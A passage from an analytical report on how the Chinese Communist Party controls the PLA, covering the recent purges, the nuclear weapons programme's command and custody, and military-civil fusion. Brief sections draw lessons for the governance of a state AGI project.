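The official charges are severe but vague. When the investigation of Zhang Youxia and Liu began, the army's newspaper accused them of encouraging "political and corruption problems" that weakened the Party's absolute leadership of the army, and accused Zhang of trampling on the chairman responsibility system. In September the Politburo accused both men of forming "self-serving cliques", disloyalty and dishonesty to the Party, and taking bribes from officers they had helped promote. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) calls the sums exceptionally large but gives no figure, and says that military prosecutors will take over the cases. Two days later the army's newspaper claimed that the expulsions had removed a political danger, according to The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger,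 says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026).

None of this has been independently tested. Wuthnow warns in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* that the Party may manufacture such statements to justify removing officers for political reasons. But a charge that suits the leader may still be true.

Some widely repeated claims have even less support. One is that investigators found missiles filled with water instead of fuel, which Wuthnow treats as a rumour. Another is that Zhang Youxia passed nuclear secrets to the CIA. The American political scientist Thomas Christensen thinks that story is probably false but useful to Xi, because officers cannot defend someone accused of treason. The charges the Politburo published in September do not include espionage.

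Zhang Shengmin's survival has also prompted much speculation. In *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, Saunders cites evidence that Zhang Shengmin was under investigation for corruption in September 2023, and infers that he turned on his peers and helped Xi collect material against them. This would explain his survival, but the authorities have confirmed neither the investigation nor his cooperation.

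### Counting the missing

The Party has never published a full list of the officers it has removed, so outsiders have compiled their own. The largest count comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, a collection of expert essays from February 2026, reports that 101 senior officers had been dismissed or gone missing since 2022.

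PLA officers have both a rank and a grade. The grade matters more because it usually corresponds to the level of the unit an officer leads. CSIS covers the top three grades, from highest to lowest: CMC members; theatre command leaders, who run the services, the theatre commands and the main CMC departments; and these leaders' deputies and equivalents. CSIS looked for people in these grades whom the authorities had expelled or dismissed, or who had stopped appearing in public.

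Only 36 of the 101 cases were officially confirmed. The other 65 are inferred from officers' unexplained absences, and some of those officers may yet reappear. But the count also leaves out everyone below the top three grades. In the CSIS collection, Fravel compares the count with a directory that lists about 176 posts in these grades. After correcting for posts that lost more than one holder, such as commander of the Rocket Force, he calculates that the purge had affected roughly 52 percent of the posts. That percentage depends on the unconfirmed cases. Losses in the Central Committee are just as uncertain. At least 16 and perhaps as many as 37 of the 44 officers chosen in 2022 had lost their positions by February 2026.

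Wuthnow uses a shorter list of better-established cases. It consists of 43 officers whom the Pentagon's 2025 China Military Power Report, an annual report to the US Congress, named as purged between 2023 and December 2025. The list predates the fall of Zhang Youxia and Liu, and Wuthnow acknowledges that it may contain mistakes. He compares it with 31 current or former generals whom an official Chinese report listed as punished between late 2012 and March 2015, during Xi's first campaign against corruption in the army.

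| | First campaign, 2012–2015 | Second campaign, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Officers on the list | 31 | 43 |
| Grade | Mostly equivalent to a US two-star general | At least 18 equivalent to four stars, 19 to three stars |
| Service | Overwhelmingly the army | Many more from the navy and Rocket Force, few from the air force |
| Typical posts | Provincial military districts and academies | CMC departments, service headquarters and theatre commands |
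| Career | Political commissars most prominent | Mostly operational commanders |

Xi went after much more powerful people the second time. In his first years he may have lacked the political strength to move against the top commanders, or needed their help with the military reform, but by 2023 neither reason stopped him.

John Culver of the Brookings Institution, also writing for CSIS, compares the purge with the upheaval in the PLA that followed the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Senior generals had spent weeks resisting the use of troops. Afterwards a faction led by Yang Shangkun, a CMC vice-chairman, and his half-brother Yang Baibing tried to remove them. By mid-1992 six of the seven regional commanders had been replaced and the CMC had shrunk from ten members to four. But Deng Xiaoping's faction fought back, and on the eve of that year's party congress both Yangs lost their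 military posts. Zhang Shengmin now has a role similar to the Yangs', and Saunders doubts that helping Xi will be enough to secure Zhang's long-term future.

### Four explanations

Wuthnow sorts the theories about Xi's motives by whether Xi acted for political reasons or to improve the military professionally, and by whether he was targeting a particular group or the whole system. This gives four explanations, which Wuthnow tests against the careers of the 43 officers.

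The purge may have started as a targeted cleanup, with Xi discovering corruption in the missile force and the procurement system and removing the people responsible, but it spread beyond those areas. In June 2024 Xi gathered his senior officers at Yan'an, the Party's wartime base, and told them to "eradicate the soil" in which corruption grows. Of the 15 officers purged before that meeting, 13 came from the Rocket Force or the Equipment Development Department. Of the 25 purged afterwards, 21 came from elsewhere, including the commander of the People's Armed Police and several naval commanders who had no obvious connection to missiles or to one another. Three more officers were purged on unclear dates.

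A purge driven by factional strife would be political and narrow. Many analysts have described a feud between a "Fujian clique" around He Weidong and Miao Hua, who had both served in the 31st Group Army on the coast facing Taiwan, and a "Shaanxi gang" around Zhang Youxia. Wuthnow finds some support for this. Eighteen of the 43 officers had served in the same command as He Weidong, or in the same region at the same time, and ten had a similar link to Miao. Seven had held senior posts in the Eastern Theatre Command, mostly while He Weidong commanded it between 2019 and 2022, and several had since moved to more important jobs elsewhere.

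Other evidence counts against the theory. Most of the 43 had no career link to either He Weidong or Miao. Only four had served in the 31st Group Army, and only three came from Fujian. The commissar who served with He Weidong in the Eastern Theatre was not purged, although it would have been hard to organise a clique there without him. Wuthnow also cites Mattingly's analysis of 12,000 promotions, which found that the vice-chairmen's patronage networks had declined sharply under Xi.

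The figure of 18 officers is hard to interpret because Wuthnow doesn't report how many of the generals who kept their jobs had also served with He. The overlap would be striking if only 10 percent of them had, but would mean nothing if 40 percent had. Any explanation based on a feud between two camps also has to account for Xi removing the leaders of both within a few months.

According to the power-consolidation theory, Xi purges the army continually so that no one in it can threaten him. The political scientist Guoguang Wu calls this a "Stalin logic", and in his view it applies even though Xi appointed the victims himself. Wuthnow thinks the theory best explains the purge of Zhang Youxia. After He Weidong's removal, Zhang and Liu were the only CMC members with operational experience, and Zhang had the standing to be a rival. Wuthnow finds the theory less useful for the other officers, since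 few had notable links to Zhang and none had served with him in his old group army. Wuthnow also points out that most senior officers survived, which was not true under Stalin.

However, the lack of links to Zhang is weak evidence against this theory. A leader who fears his generals as a group has no reason to remove only the friends of one of them. He would remove the operational commanders, who are best able to use troops against him and who make up most of Wuthnow's list.

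Wuthnow prefers the fourth explanation, that Xi wanted to make the whole PLA ready for war. Xi has told the PLA to meet certain goals by its centenary in 2027, including being able to win a decisive victory over Taiwan and deter the United States from intervening. These are targets for capability, and Wuthnow rejects the common reading of 2027 as an invasion date. The order of the purge fits the goals fairly well, because the Rocket Force is central to deterring the United States and the Eastern Theatre would lead any attack on Taiwan. In 2025 the PLA told its inspectors to look for training that departed from real combat. Wuthnow suggests that they may have caught He and his associates hiding poor results, although no public evidence confirms this.

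His data are more useful for ruling out the two narrow theories than for choosing between the two broad ones. The officers who must get the fleet and missiles ready for war are largely the same people who could use them against Xi, so their jobs don't show which concern led him to dismiss them. Much of the direct evidence for the readiness theory comes from the PLA's own circulars and editorials, which have the same weakness as its criminal charges. The later charges against Zhang Youxia stress cliques and disloyalty, which is slight evidence for the political explanation in his case.

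Zhang may have frightened Xi or made too little progress towards the 2027 goals, but Christensen doubts that the two explanations can be separated, because Xi could have taken slow progress as a sign of disloyalty. Christensen calls the corruption charge a "red herring", because anyone who reached the top of the PLA had paid bribes, taken them or tolerated them. If he is right, Xi could have removed almost any general for corruption, so the charge doesn't explain why he chose these.

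### The old bargain and the limits of "absolute leadership"

Saunders describes a system of conditional compliance, in which the PLA had long traded loyalty for autonomy. Xi had claimed the right to decide everything long before the purge, but in practice he respected many of the PLA's institutional interests. Each part of the force got a proportional share of promotions, and generals who waited their turn eventually got a chance at the top jobs. Xi could not run the army alone because, as Saunders puts it, "the scarcest resource in government is high-level attention," so he worked through generals he trusted. Because he followed the PLA's customs on seniority, he had to pick them from a small group of officers, most of whom were probably corrupt. Zhang Youxia appeared to be the most important of these allies.

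Saunders suspects that the Rocket Force scandal convinced Xi that this arrangement didn't work. He thinks the purge ended Xi's respect for the PLA's interests and "may break" the bargain, since the lower-ranking generals have no senior patrons left to protect them. He also thinks Xi isolated Zhang Youxia before moving against him, and probably let Zhang believe he was part of the solution.

Wuthnow sees the same events as evidence of a limit to Xi's power. At Gutian in 2014, Xi warned his officers about corruption, and he made examples of two former vice-chairmen, Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong. If officers had listened or been frightened enough, he would not have needed a second, larger purge. Instead, corruption spread through several systems under people he had promoted himself. Wuthnow concludes that Xi's search for "absolute leadership" has been incomplete, even at the height of his power.

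These two judgements are compatible. Saunders describes the decisions Xi will no longer leave to the PLA, above all who reaches the top, while Wuthnow describes how well Xi can make the organisation behave as he wants. Saunders's claim holds for only part of the bargain, because the PLA lost its say over its own leadership but kept the right to investigate itself. The CMC's discipline inspectors built the case against Zhang Youxia, and military prosecutors will bring it to a military court. As far as outsiders can tell, no civilian agency was given access to the army's files when Xi dismissed Zhang, the most powerful soldier in China.

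The purge shows that, under subjective control, Xi could remove officers much more easily than he could govern them. He could dismiss anyone, including an old associate with a famous name and a war record, and no unit is known to have resisted. But he had picked these men partly for their loyalty, and it did not make them honest. Dismissal also works only after the leader learns that something is wrong, and several of the people whose job was to tell Xi, including Miao and Zhong, were themselves purged.

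Huntington expected subjective control to weaken an army, and the purge has probably weakened the PLA in the short run. The Eastern Theatre had no commander for nine months in 2025. Bonny Lin, who directs the China project at CSIS, notes that the PLA took three or four days to answer a Taiwanese provocation with a large exercise in 2024, but 19 days in April 2025 and 12 days that December. She acknowledges that Beijing may have had political reasons to wait. Suyash Desai, however, found that the number of exercises on the Indian border stayed roughly constant although six senior officers there had been purged, which suggests that routine work can continue after leaders are removed.

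The PLA may find it harder to replace the purged leaders than their plans. An officer normally spends three to five years in a grade before promotion. Fravel estimates that the purge has cut the pool of candidates for the theatre-level posts by more than a third. Wuthnow expects the disruption to pass, and thinks better-educated and more experienced officers could make the PLA more dangerous by the 2030s. But these officers may also be less willing to contradict Xi. Christensen fears that if Zhang and Liu were purged for expressing realistic doubts about the 2027 goals, their successors will report only good news to their superiors.

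The same problem would probably arise in a state AGI project. UA.News' *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo* reports that the October expulsions also included several defence-industry executives. A senior post in a weapons company therefore gave no protection. Xi could presumably dismiss the head of an AGI project as easily as he dismissed a vice-chairman, but he would first have to learn that the project was failing.

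### Four ways to keep control

Saunders describes four models Xi might use to control the PLA in future. He thinks that none is likely to solve the problem and that it may have no solution.

Xi could keep the present structure and fill it with younger generals. Most operational commanders serve in only one region until they reach the grade of deputy corps leader, so younger generals have had less time than their seniors to build networks across the PLA and might be more obedient. They may also be less corrupt. But they rose through the same promotion system, and Xi would still be choosing from what Saunders calls a "somewhat dirty pool".

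A second possibility is to strengthen the political work system and the inspectors. The PLA could monitor its generals' communications more closely, examine anything that involves contracts or money, and move commissars and inspectors around before they make friends with the people they watch. This would be politically easy because it leaves the PLA in charge of itself. Xi tried roughly this in 2016, and Saunders thinks it failed because the monitors became corrupt. In early 2026 he named Zhong as a probable example, and the Party's decision to expel Zhong that October is consistent with Saunders's suspicion. For this to work, Xi would have to choose senior officers himself or find someone he trusted to do it, which is the arrangement that failed with Miao.

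In the third model, which Saunders calls "permanent revolution", Xi would keep transferring and purging senior officers so that none stayed in a post long enough to become corrupt or disobedient. This would do the army serious harm, because generals would not have time to learn their jobs or get to know their subordinates, and would spend much of that time worrying about their own safety. It could also endanger Xi, since frightened generals might decide that removing him was safer than waiting to be purged.

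The fourth model would use outsiders to monitor the PLA. Xi could give the police ministry or the Ministry of State Security, which handles espionage and counter-intelligence, access to the PLA's communications and operations, and give them more of the PLA's responsibility for domestic security. Many authoritarian governments have rival security agencies watch one another in this way, but the PLA's autonomy has so far ruled it out in China. Control over military information has long been one of the PLA's main sources of bureaucratic power, and taking it away would probably cause more resentment than any other option. It would also give the secret police leverage over the PLA, so Xi would have to monitor them as well. Saunders also mentions independent journalists and legislators as outside monitors, but thinks Xi is very unlikely to accept them.

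Brian Hart of CSIS raises a different possibility: appointing a civilian vice-chairman of the CMC, which would give the Party a second civilian at the top of the army. But that post has traditionally gone to the next leader. Xi himself received it in 2010, two years before he took over the Party. Appointing a civilian now would in effect name a successor, and Hart expects Xi to stay in power beyond the 2027 congress. Xi's interest in keeping the succession open therefore works against stronger civilian control of the army.

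Saunders predicts a mixture of the first two models, with younger generals, modest improvements in monitoring, and more of Xi's own time spent on the PLA. The outcome of the Fifth Plenum partly fits his prediction. The Central Committee praised the Party's "self-reform" as one of two ways to avoid decline, alongside the people's oversight of government, and it promoted Zhang Shengmin, the PLA's chief investigator. The promotion suggests that Xi still prefers to have the PLA police itself. But no younger general had joined the CMC by early November 2026, as Saunders's prediction would require. According to UA.News, the Japan Times judged that Zhang Shengmin may play a key part in choosing and vetting the new commanders. If he does control the vetting, Xi will depend on one officer's judgement of all the others.

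Whatever Xi chooses may not outlast him. Saunders expects a successor to have less power in the Party, less knowledge of military affairs and fewer contacts in the PLA than Xi. To get the army's cooperation, such a leader might have to give back some of the autonomy that Xi has taken away.

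## The nuclear weapons programme: how the Party ran its largest secret technology project

Party leaders always kept tighter control over nuclear weapons than over the PLA's promotions and money. They decided whether to build the bomb, when to test it and what it was for, and a committee under the premier ran the work. The programme became known as "two bombs, one satellite" because it concentrated on nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellites. It is the closest Chinese precedent for a state AGI project, since it was secret, expensive and scientifically difficult, and the leaders believed the country's security depended on it.

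Mao and his colleagues decided to build an atomic bomb in 1955. The Soviet Union played a critical part at first, but the Chinese did most of the work without foreign help, according to *China Builds the Bomb*, Publishers Weekly's review of the history by John Lewis and Xue Litai. Lewis and Xue wrote that the amount the Chinese had chosen to publish "truly surprised us", but the Party was still selective. It decides which parts of its nuclear past the country commemorates, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *How China learned to love the bomb*. A Party history journal published one of the key letters about the first test only in 1994. The record therefore probably contains more about successful decisions than about failed ones.

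### Zhou Enlai's special committee

The Second Ministry of Machine Building, a state ministry outside the PLA, was responsible for developing the bomb. In 1958 it gained a weapons bureau, the Ninth Bureau, and an institute in Beijing to study Soviet data. The bureau also built a research and manufacturing base, known as Base 221 or Factory 221, on the grasslands of Qinghai province. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the Beijing institute did most of the weapons work until about 1964, when the base was ready. In February 1964 the bureau and the institute merged to form the Ninth Academy.

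Marshal Nie Rongzhen headed the defence science commission, a PLA body that directed military research. Neither his commission nor the Second Ministry, which was the nuclear ministry, could make the rest of the government help, so in July 1961, during a famine, the Central Committee ordered other organisations to supply what the ministry lacked. Its decision, now in the Wilson Center (1961) archive, required the health ministry to transfer about 20 medical researchers and 30 senior doctors, and to find a hospital in Beijing for the nuclear ministry's patients. The trade union federation had to give up a large sanatorium, and all the nuclear ministry's supplies were to travel as military freight. The Central Committee sent the order to the CMC as well as to the civilian ministries.

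The leadership could hardly keep settling such requests one by one, so in 1962 it created the Central Special Committee, through which the Party's top leaders managed the weapons projects directly (Cheung 2025, *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*). Its fifteen members were Premier Zhou Enlai, seven vice-premiers and seven officials of ministerial rank. They included Nie, the PLA's chief of staff Luo Ruiqing, and Liu Jie, who ran the Second Ministry. The ministers for metals and chemicals were also members, so the committee included the official who could order production of any special alloy the bomb needed.

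| Body | Hierarchy | Its part in the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Mao and the Standing Committee | Party | Decided when to test and what the weapons were for |
| Central Special Committee | Party | Coordinated the ministries and the PLA, and prepared choices for Mao |
| Second Ministry | State | Designed and built the bomb |
| Defence science commission | PLA | Directed military research and testing |
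| CMC | Party | Commanded the missile force once it existed |

Much of the special committee's power came from Zhou. As premier he could commit the ministries, and as a member of the Standing Committee he could take a question straight to Mao. He also gave instructions to generals, which Premier Wen Jiabao could not do even for earthquake relief in 2008. The committee is therefore an important exception to the rule that the chairman is the only civilian who directs soldiers. A premier without the kind of backing Zhou had from Mao might have found the same committee much less useful.

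### How the decision to test reached Mao

In April 1964 the committee set up a command department for the first test, headed by Zhang Aiping, a general who reported directly to Zhou. ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an extract from a book by Fravel, describes how Zhang and a vice-minister of the Second Ministry supervised a trial of all the components in August. Zhang reported the results over a special telephone line between Zhou's office and the test site at Lop Nor, in the Xinjiang desert.

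The committee met on 16 and 17 September to discuss the date. Some members wanted to test in October and others in the spring. It did not settle the matter itself. On 21 September, Zhou (1964), in *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion*, gave Mao three options:

1. Test between mid-October and early November, which would need at least 20 days of preparation.
2. Test in April or May 1965, with an air-dropped bomb soon afterwards. The site would then need to prepare for winter in October.
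3. Postpone the test for strategic reasons, until it fitted in with the construction of new bases and the production of missiles and warheads.

Zhou wanted a meeting by the 24th and proposed that three other senior leaders join the Standing Committee for it. Mao preferred the earliest option, saying, "Since it will scare people, let's do it earlier." The leaders then avoided the first days of October, when foreign dignitaries would be in China for National Day.

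They left the final choice of day to the team at the site. Zhang sent his assistant to Beijing with a new weather forecast and a proposal to wait for a clear period between 15 and 20 October. In *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al* (1964), written early on 11 October, Zhou told Mao and seven others that the team would pick the day and hour according to the weather and then inform Beijing. The bomb exploded on 16 October.

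By Fravel's count, Zhou allowed eight people to know the date: the members of the Standing Committee, the CMC's two vice-chairmen, and Peng Zhen, the mayor of Beijing. But Zhou's letter of 11 October omits two members of the Standing Committee, Zhu De and Chen Yun, and includes Nie and Luo. Access seems to have depended on a person's role in the test and closeness to Mao as well as on formal rank.

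Party leaders also decided what the weapon was for. In the week of the test, Zhou supervised a small group, including a diplomat and the editor of the *People's Daily*, that drafted a public pledge that China would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. Mao and five other leaders received the draft for approval. Fravel argues that the pledge has constrained military planners ever since, because only the top Party leaders may change it. The PLA could decide how to make its missiles survive a first strike but could not plan to strike first itself. A 1996 textbook on strategy for the missile force mentions the pledge 18 times.

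Soon after the test, Zhou passed on the leadership's schedule, which called for an air-dropped bomb in 1965, a nuclear-armed missile in 1966 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. The programme met all three dates, even though the Cultural Revolution began in 1966.

### What scientists could decide, and where politics broke in

Scientists had considerable freedom over how to make the weapons work, because the politicians did not understand the physics and needed scientists to tell them what was possible. Cheung notes that most Chinese research at the time copied foreign designs, while the strategic weapons programmes had to do original work because they had no access to foreign technology. Before the live test of a nuclear-armed missile in October 1966, Qian Xuesen, the founder of the missile programme, certified that the test was feasible. Mao and Zhou authorised the launch and Nie supervised it.

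Scientists had less influence over which weapons China should have. In the late 1970s, Zhou Guangzhao, then director of the Ninth Academy, argued for research on a neutron bomb, a weapon that kills mainly by radiation. According to NDU Press (2015), the physicist Zhu Guangya discussed priorities with Deng Xiaoping and other members of the Central Special Committee in 1978 and 1979. At committee meetings in those years, Nie proposed cancelling a tactical nuclear weapon because it did not fit a policy of self-defence and no first use. The committee agreed, according to the encyclopaedia article *Nie Rongzhen*.

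About 30,000 people were stationed at Factory 221, and the Los Angeles Times' *‘Factory’ emerges from cloud of secrecy* reports that most did not know their work had produced an atomic bomb. This secrecy meant that few people could object to the project or judge how well it was going.

The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies inside the Party, reached the weapons institutes. CIA's *The Fate of China's Intellectual Community During the Cultural Revolution* describes damage to nuclear installations and the arrest of leading physicists. One was Qian Sanqiang, the head of the Atomic Energy Institute, who had studied in Paris. Another, Wang Ganchang, was accused of relying too much on foreign textbooks. American analysts were watching a closed country from outside, so individual arrests may not have happened as they reported. But in June 1968 members of a political faction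 did beat to death Yao Tongbin, a specialist in rocket materials. Zhou then had officials draw up a list of scientists to protect.

The campaign also removed most of the group that had approved the first test. By the end of 1967, the Party had purged five of the eight people Zhou wrote to on 11 October 1964: Liu Shaoqi, Deng Xiaoping, Peng Zhen, He Long and Luo Ruiqing. A sixth, Lin Biao, died in 1971 while fleeing the country. Nie lost control of the defence science commission either in 1969, when he resigned according to the encyclopaedia article, or in 1975, when Zhang Aiping replaced him according to NDU Press.

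*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues that the programme kept to its schedule partly because the Central Committee and the PLA protected it from Mao's interventions. That is plausible for the campaigns Mao set off, but not for his decisions about weapons, since he personally approved the most important tests. He was the programme's most powerful supporter, though he also caused its worst disruption. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* disputes a story that Red Guards, the young militants of the Cultural Revolution, pushed through the 1966 missile test.

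The bomb tests may also give too favourable a picture, because the Party could concentrate its protection on a few urgent goals. The missile command system took much longer to develop. The CMC issued rules for it in 1967, but the missile force could not launch nuclear weapons independently until 1984. Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People’s Republic of China*, attributes part of the delay to the political turmoil.

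### Who holds the finished weapon

Cunningham distinguishes negative control, which prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without permission, from positive control, which ensures that the weapon fires when the leaders order it. The two conflict because every lock or extra step that stops a rogue officer can also delay an authorised launch. When Chinese leaders have had to choose between strict control and protecting the force from a first strike, they have chosen strict control.

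Their main method is to keep warheads away from missiles, so a missile commander who wanted to start a war would have no warhead to launch. In peacetime most warheads are in storage, and the central depot is inside a mountain in Shaanxi province. Arms Control Wonk's *China's Centralized Warhead Storage* (2010) quotes Mark Stokes, a specialist on China's missile forces, who describes a storage and handling system separate from the missile bases.

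Custody is centralised, but the military holds it. The Rocket Force runs both the missile bases and Base 67, which oversees the central stockpile. The Party relies on dividing the job between soldiers, much as it divides command of a brigade between a commander and a commissar.

China probably also has technical locks that prevent anyone without authorisation from using a warhead. Its weapons scientists asked the United States for help with such locks in the 1990s. The Americans refused, and China probably developed its own or got help from Russia. Cunningham points out that China kept storing warheads separately after this, although the locks should have made it unnecessary.

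Only the Party's top leaders can release the weapons. In Cunningham's account, both the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee must authorise a higher alert or a launch, and there is no evidence that they have delegated this power. Orders go from the CMC's joint operations centre to the Rocket Force headquarters and then down to the bases and launch units, though the headquarters can also contact a unit directly. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) quotes an April 2026 report in which the Chinese government described the command of its nuclear forces as "highly centralized" and named only the CMC as the source of orders.

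It is unclear whether the Standing Committee could stop a launch that the chairman wanted. Orders to the troops run through the CMC, where Xi has the final word, so in practice the decision is probably his.

Kristensen and colleagues set out six stages between ordinary readiness and a launch:

1. At the everyday level of alert, units maintain standing readiness.
2. Missile bases speed up their preparations and tighten security.
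3. The bases, their air defences and their ground crews move to maximum readiness.
4. Designated base commanders receive authority to launch, but only once a formal order arrives.
5. A preparatory order sets the exact timing. Mobile launchers enter their launch sites, and silo crews begin their final preparations.
6. The CMC gives the formal order to fire.

This sequence works well if a crisis develops slowly. Kristensen and colleagues think a nuclear attack on China would probably follow a period of tension, which would give the PLA time to join warheads to missiles. They also note that an attacker could not destroy every launcher hidden in mountain tunnels, so China can wait.

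But China is building forces that could react much faster. It now has about 620 warheads and has built or is building about 350 new silos. The Pentagon believes that more than 100 of these silos contain missiles. It also believes China is preparing for launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's missiles land. Cunningham wrote in 2019 that China was probably about a decade away from a working system of early-warning satellites. According to the Pentagon, China probably had five in orbit by early 2025.

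During a November 2021 exercise, a battalion commander learned that an enemy missile would "kill" his unit in five minutes. He ordered an immediate launch instead of evacuating. The published account does not specify whether the unit's missiles were nuclear or conventional. A nuclear unit in that position would need either an order from Beijing within five minutes or permission in advance. The Standing Committee could hardly meet in that time, so the decision would fall to one person or to whoever already had authority to fire.

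Kristensen and colleagues do not think the evidence proves that China has changed its policy. The silos and satellites could also help it disperse its forces and retaliate quickly after an attack. Submarines may put more pressure on central control. Some American officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that Chinese submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol, but nobody has confirmed this. If communications fail, an officer can deliver a launch order by hand on land but not to a submarine at sea. Cunningham suggests that the leadership might therefore consider giving crews some authority beforehand.

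Kristensen and colleagues think the purges, by contrast, make it unlikely that Xi would hand over warheads to the military in normal times. He replaced the Rocket Force's two purged leaders with officers from the navy and air force. American intelligence had also reported that corruption left some silo lids unable to open properly for a launch. Satellite images from spring 2024 show covers over more than 30 silos in one field, which Kristensen and colleagues interpret as a sign of repairs. Party leaders may therefore have firmly controlled who could fire these missiles without knowing enough about whether they would work.

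### From the bomb to AI

The committee would be fairly easy to copy. The Party resumed direct leadership of weapons projects after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The top leaders oversaw a crash programme, known as 995, in which the PLA and the weapons industry developed anti-satellite weapons, stealth fighters and other systems. Yet Hu Jintao apparently knew too little in advance about the tests of both the anti-satellite weapons and the fighters. Zhou had followed the first nuclear test by telephone, so the difference may be how closely each leader involved himself. Cheung regards the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in 2023, as an almost complete return to the Cold War model.

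The outlook behind the programme has also lasted. The Belfer Center's *China's Techno-Warriors*, a summary of Evan Feigenbaum's book, describes how a military approach to development became part of the leaders' thinking and of China's institutions. In 1987 Qian Xuesen was still telling colleagues to prepare for a century of "intellectual warfare".

In the 1960s the state controlled the uranium, employed the physicists and was the only customer for the bomb, so Zhou's committee could move people and materials without bankrupting any business. Today private companies build many of China's leading AI models and sell them to businesses and consumers, whose payments help finance further research. A committee that took over those companies for a secret project could lose that income and some of the staff. Cheung describes a newer approach that combines state and market resources, in which state-owned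 enterprises lead about two dozen national innovation consortia that include private companies, universities and research institutes.

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, because AI developers need large numbers of them and China has struggled to make the best ones. In 2018, a newspaper close to China's science ministry listed semiconductors and the machines that print them among 35 technologies that foreigners controlled. If chips stayed scarce, a committee could ration them and so gain some of the power over private laboratories that Zhou had over ministries. This is an inference, and it would weaken as chips became plentiful.

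An AI project would also be harder for leaders to judge. The explosion at Lop Nor showed Mao that the bomb worked, so he did not have to rely on a general's opinion. No single test could show as clearly that an AI system had reached AGI or would remain reliable in new situations, so leaders would depend on reports from the people running the project, as they did with the silo lids.

Custody would pose the greatest difficulty. A warhead deters an enemy even while stored in a mountain, so the Party can keep it apart from its missile for years with little disadvantage. An AI system is useful only while it is running, and anyone with access to its trained parameters can copy them. The Party could keep the parameters in guarded data centres and limit who may use them, but operators would need access daily, even in peacetime.

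## Military-civil fusion: the policy, its machinery and its results

Zhou's committee worked in a planned economy whose defence industry had its own budgets, managers, technical standards and secrecy rules, and had little to do with civilian producers. Through military-civil fusion, the Party is trying to connect defence and civilian industry, now that private companies develop much of the technology the PLA wants. Officials mainly license, fund and encourage those companies, so the policy's results are evidence of how well the Party can get military help from people who do not work for it.

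### Why the Party wanted fusion

The policy grew out of a shortage of money. As Lafferty (2019) explains in *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms*, Chinese strategists agreed after the 1991 Gulf War that technology decided modern wars, but the weapons they wanted kept getting more expensive. Party leaders did not want to pay for them by diverting money from the rest of the economy, partly because they thought the Soviet Union had ruined itself that way. They wanted the same investments to bring both civilian and military benefits. For example, two institutes would no longer receive separate grants to study the same technology, and the PLA would buy ordinary goods from cheaper civilian suppliers.

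Technology can move from the military to civilian industry or the other way. Defence companies began making civilian products soon after Mao's death, and for a long time this was the only part of the policy with solid institutions behind it. Moving civilian technology, staff and money into the military, which analysts call "spin-on", began later and has proved harder, but it is the part that matters for AI. According to an article in the Party journal *Qiushi*, quoted by Lafferty, defence research drove the technological revolutions of the twentieth century, while disruptive change now usually starts in the civilian sector. The government applied this reasoning in its national AI plan of July 2017, which called for fusion so that the military could use companies' advances.

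### A commission with enough rank

Before Xi, the policy was generally known as civil-military integration, and no single body was in charge of it. A 2010 guideline from the State Council and the CMC gave management duties to at least 20 institutions. The highest body that worked only on integration was a department in the industry ministry, and it could not give orders to the more senior agencies that ran research and weapons production. In 2012 officials from 23 military and civilian departments began to meet every year, but they all had the same rank, so none could settle a dispute. The nuclear ministry had a similar problem in 1961, before the Party's leaders put the premier in charge.

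In March 2015 Xi announced that fusion would become a national strategy, and the Politburo ratified his decision a year later. On 22 January 2017 the Party announced a Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development, with Xi as chairman. Three other Standing Committee members, including Premier Li Keqiang, became vice-chairmen, and both vice-chairmen of the CMC were among the first members. Like the National Security Commission, the commission brought civilian leaders and generals together, and it outranked every ministry and PLA department that had previously failed to cooperate.

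The provinces then set up fusion commissions, each with an office to do the daily work, and some cities followed. Inside the PLA, the CMC's planning department opened a fusion bureau and the CMC's Science and Technology Commission opened a fusion office. In testimony to a US congressional commission, *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) finds it difficult to tell how well these bodies coordinate. Xi's commission could settle disputes between ministries, but it needed thousands of local officials and managers to look for worthwhile projects.

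### How a civilian product reaches the PLA

An imaginary start-up in Shenzhen, with software that lets drones navigate without satellite signals, can illustrate how the machinery fits together.

The start-up first has to learn what the PLA wants. In January 2015 the PLA's armaments department opened a website for procurement notices. The CMC's Equipment Development Department took over the site after the military reform. According to Lafferty, the site listed more than 1,000 projects for competitive bidding in each of 2016 and 2017. The PLA also publishes equipment catalogues for companies that list the research it needs.

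A start-up that wants to work on advanced weapons will often need a licence. Kania describes an application process so long and expensive that it put companies off, although regulators later cut the number of certificates from four to three. About 1,000 private companies held the certificate for weapons research and production in 2016, and about 2,300 held a similar permit for equipment manufacturers in 2018. These are different documents, so the two figures can't be used to measure growth in the number of private suppliers.

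The software must also work with military equipment. Military and civilian standards often overlapped or conflicted, which could force a supplier to redesign a product it already sold. In 2018 the government drew up a plan to reconcile the standards, and in 2019 it issued further instructions.

Joint laboratories bring the military and civilian sides together before anyone has a product to adapt. In 2016 the PLA's Naval Engineering University founded a laboratory for undersea optical networks with two companies and a civilian university. Tianjin's local government set up a fusion centre for AI that works with the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading think tank.

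The start-up could seek money from one of the fusion funds that the finance ministry and many provinces and cities launched, mostly between about 2016 and 2020. One fund reportedly raised 30.2 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) in its first round. Kania warns that the sums these funds announced may not match what they invested.

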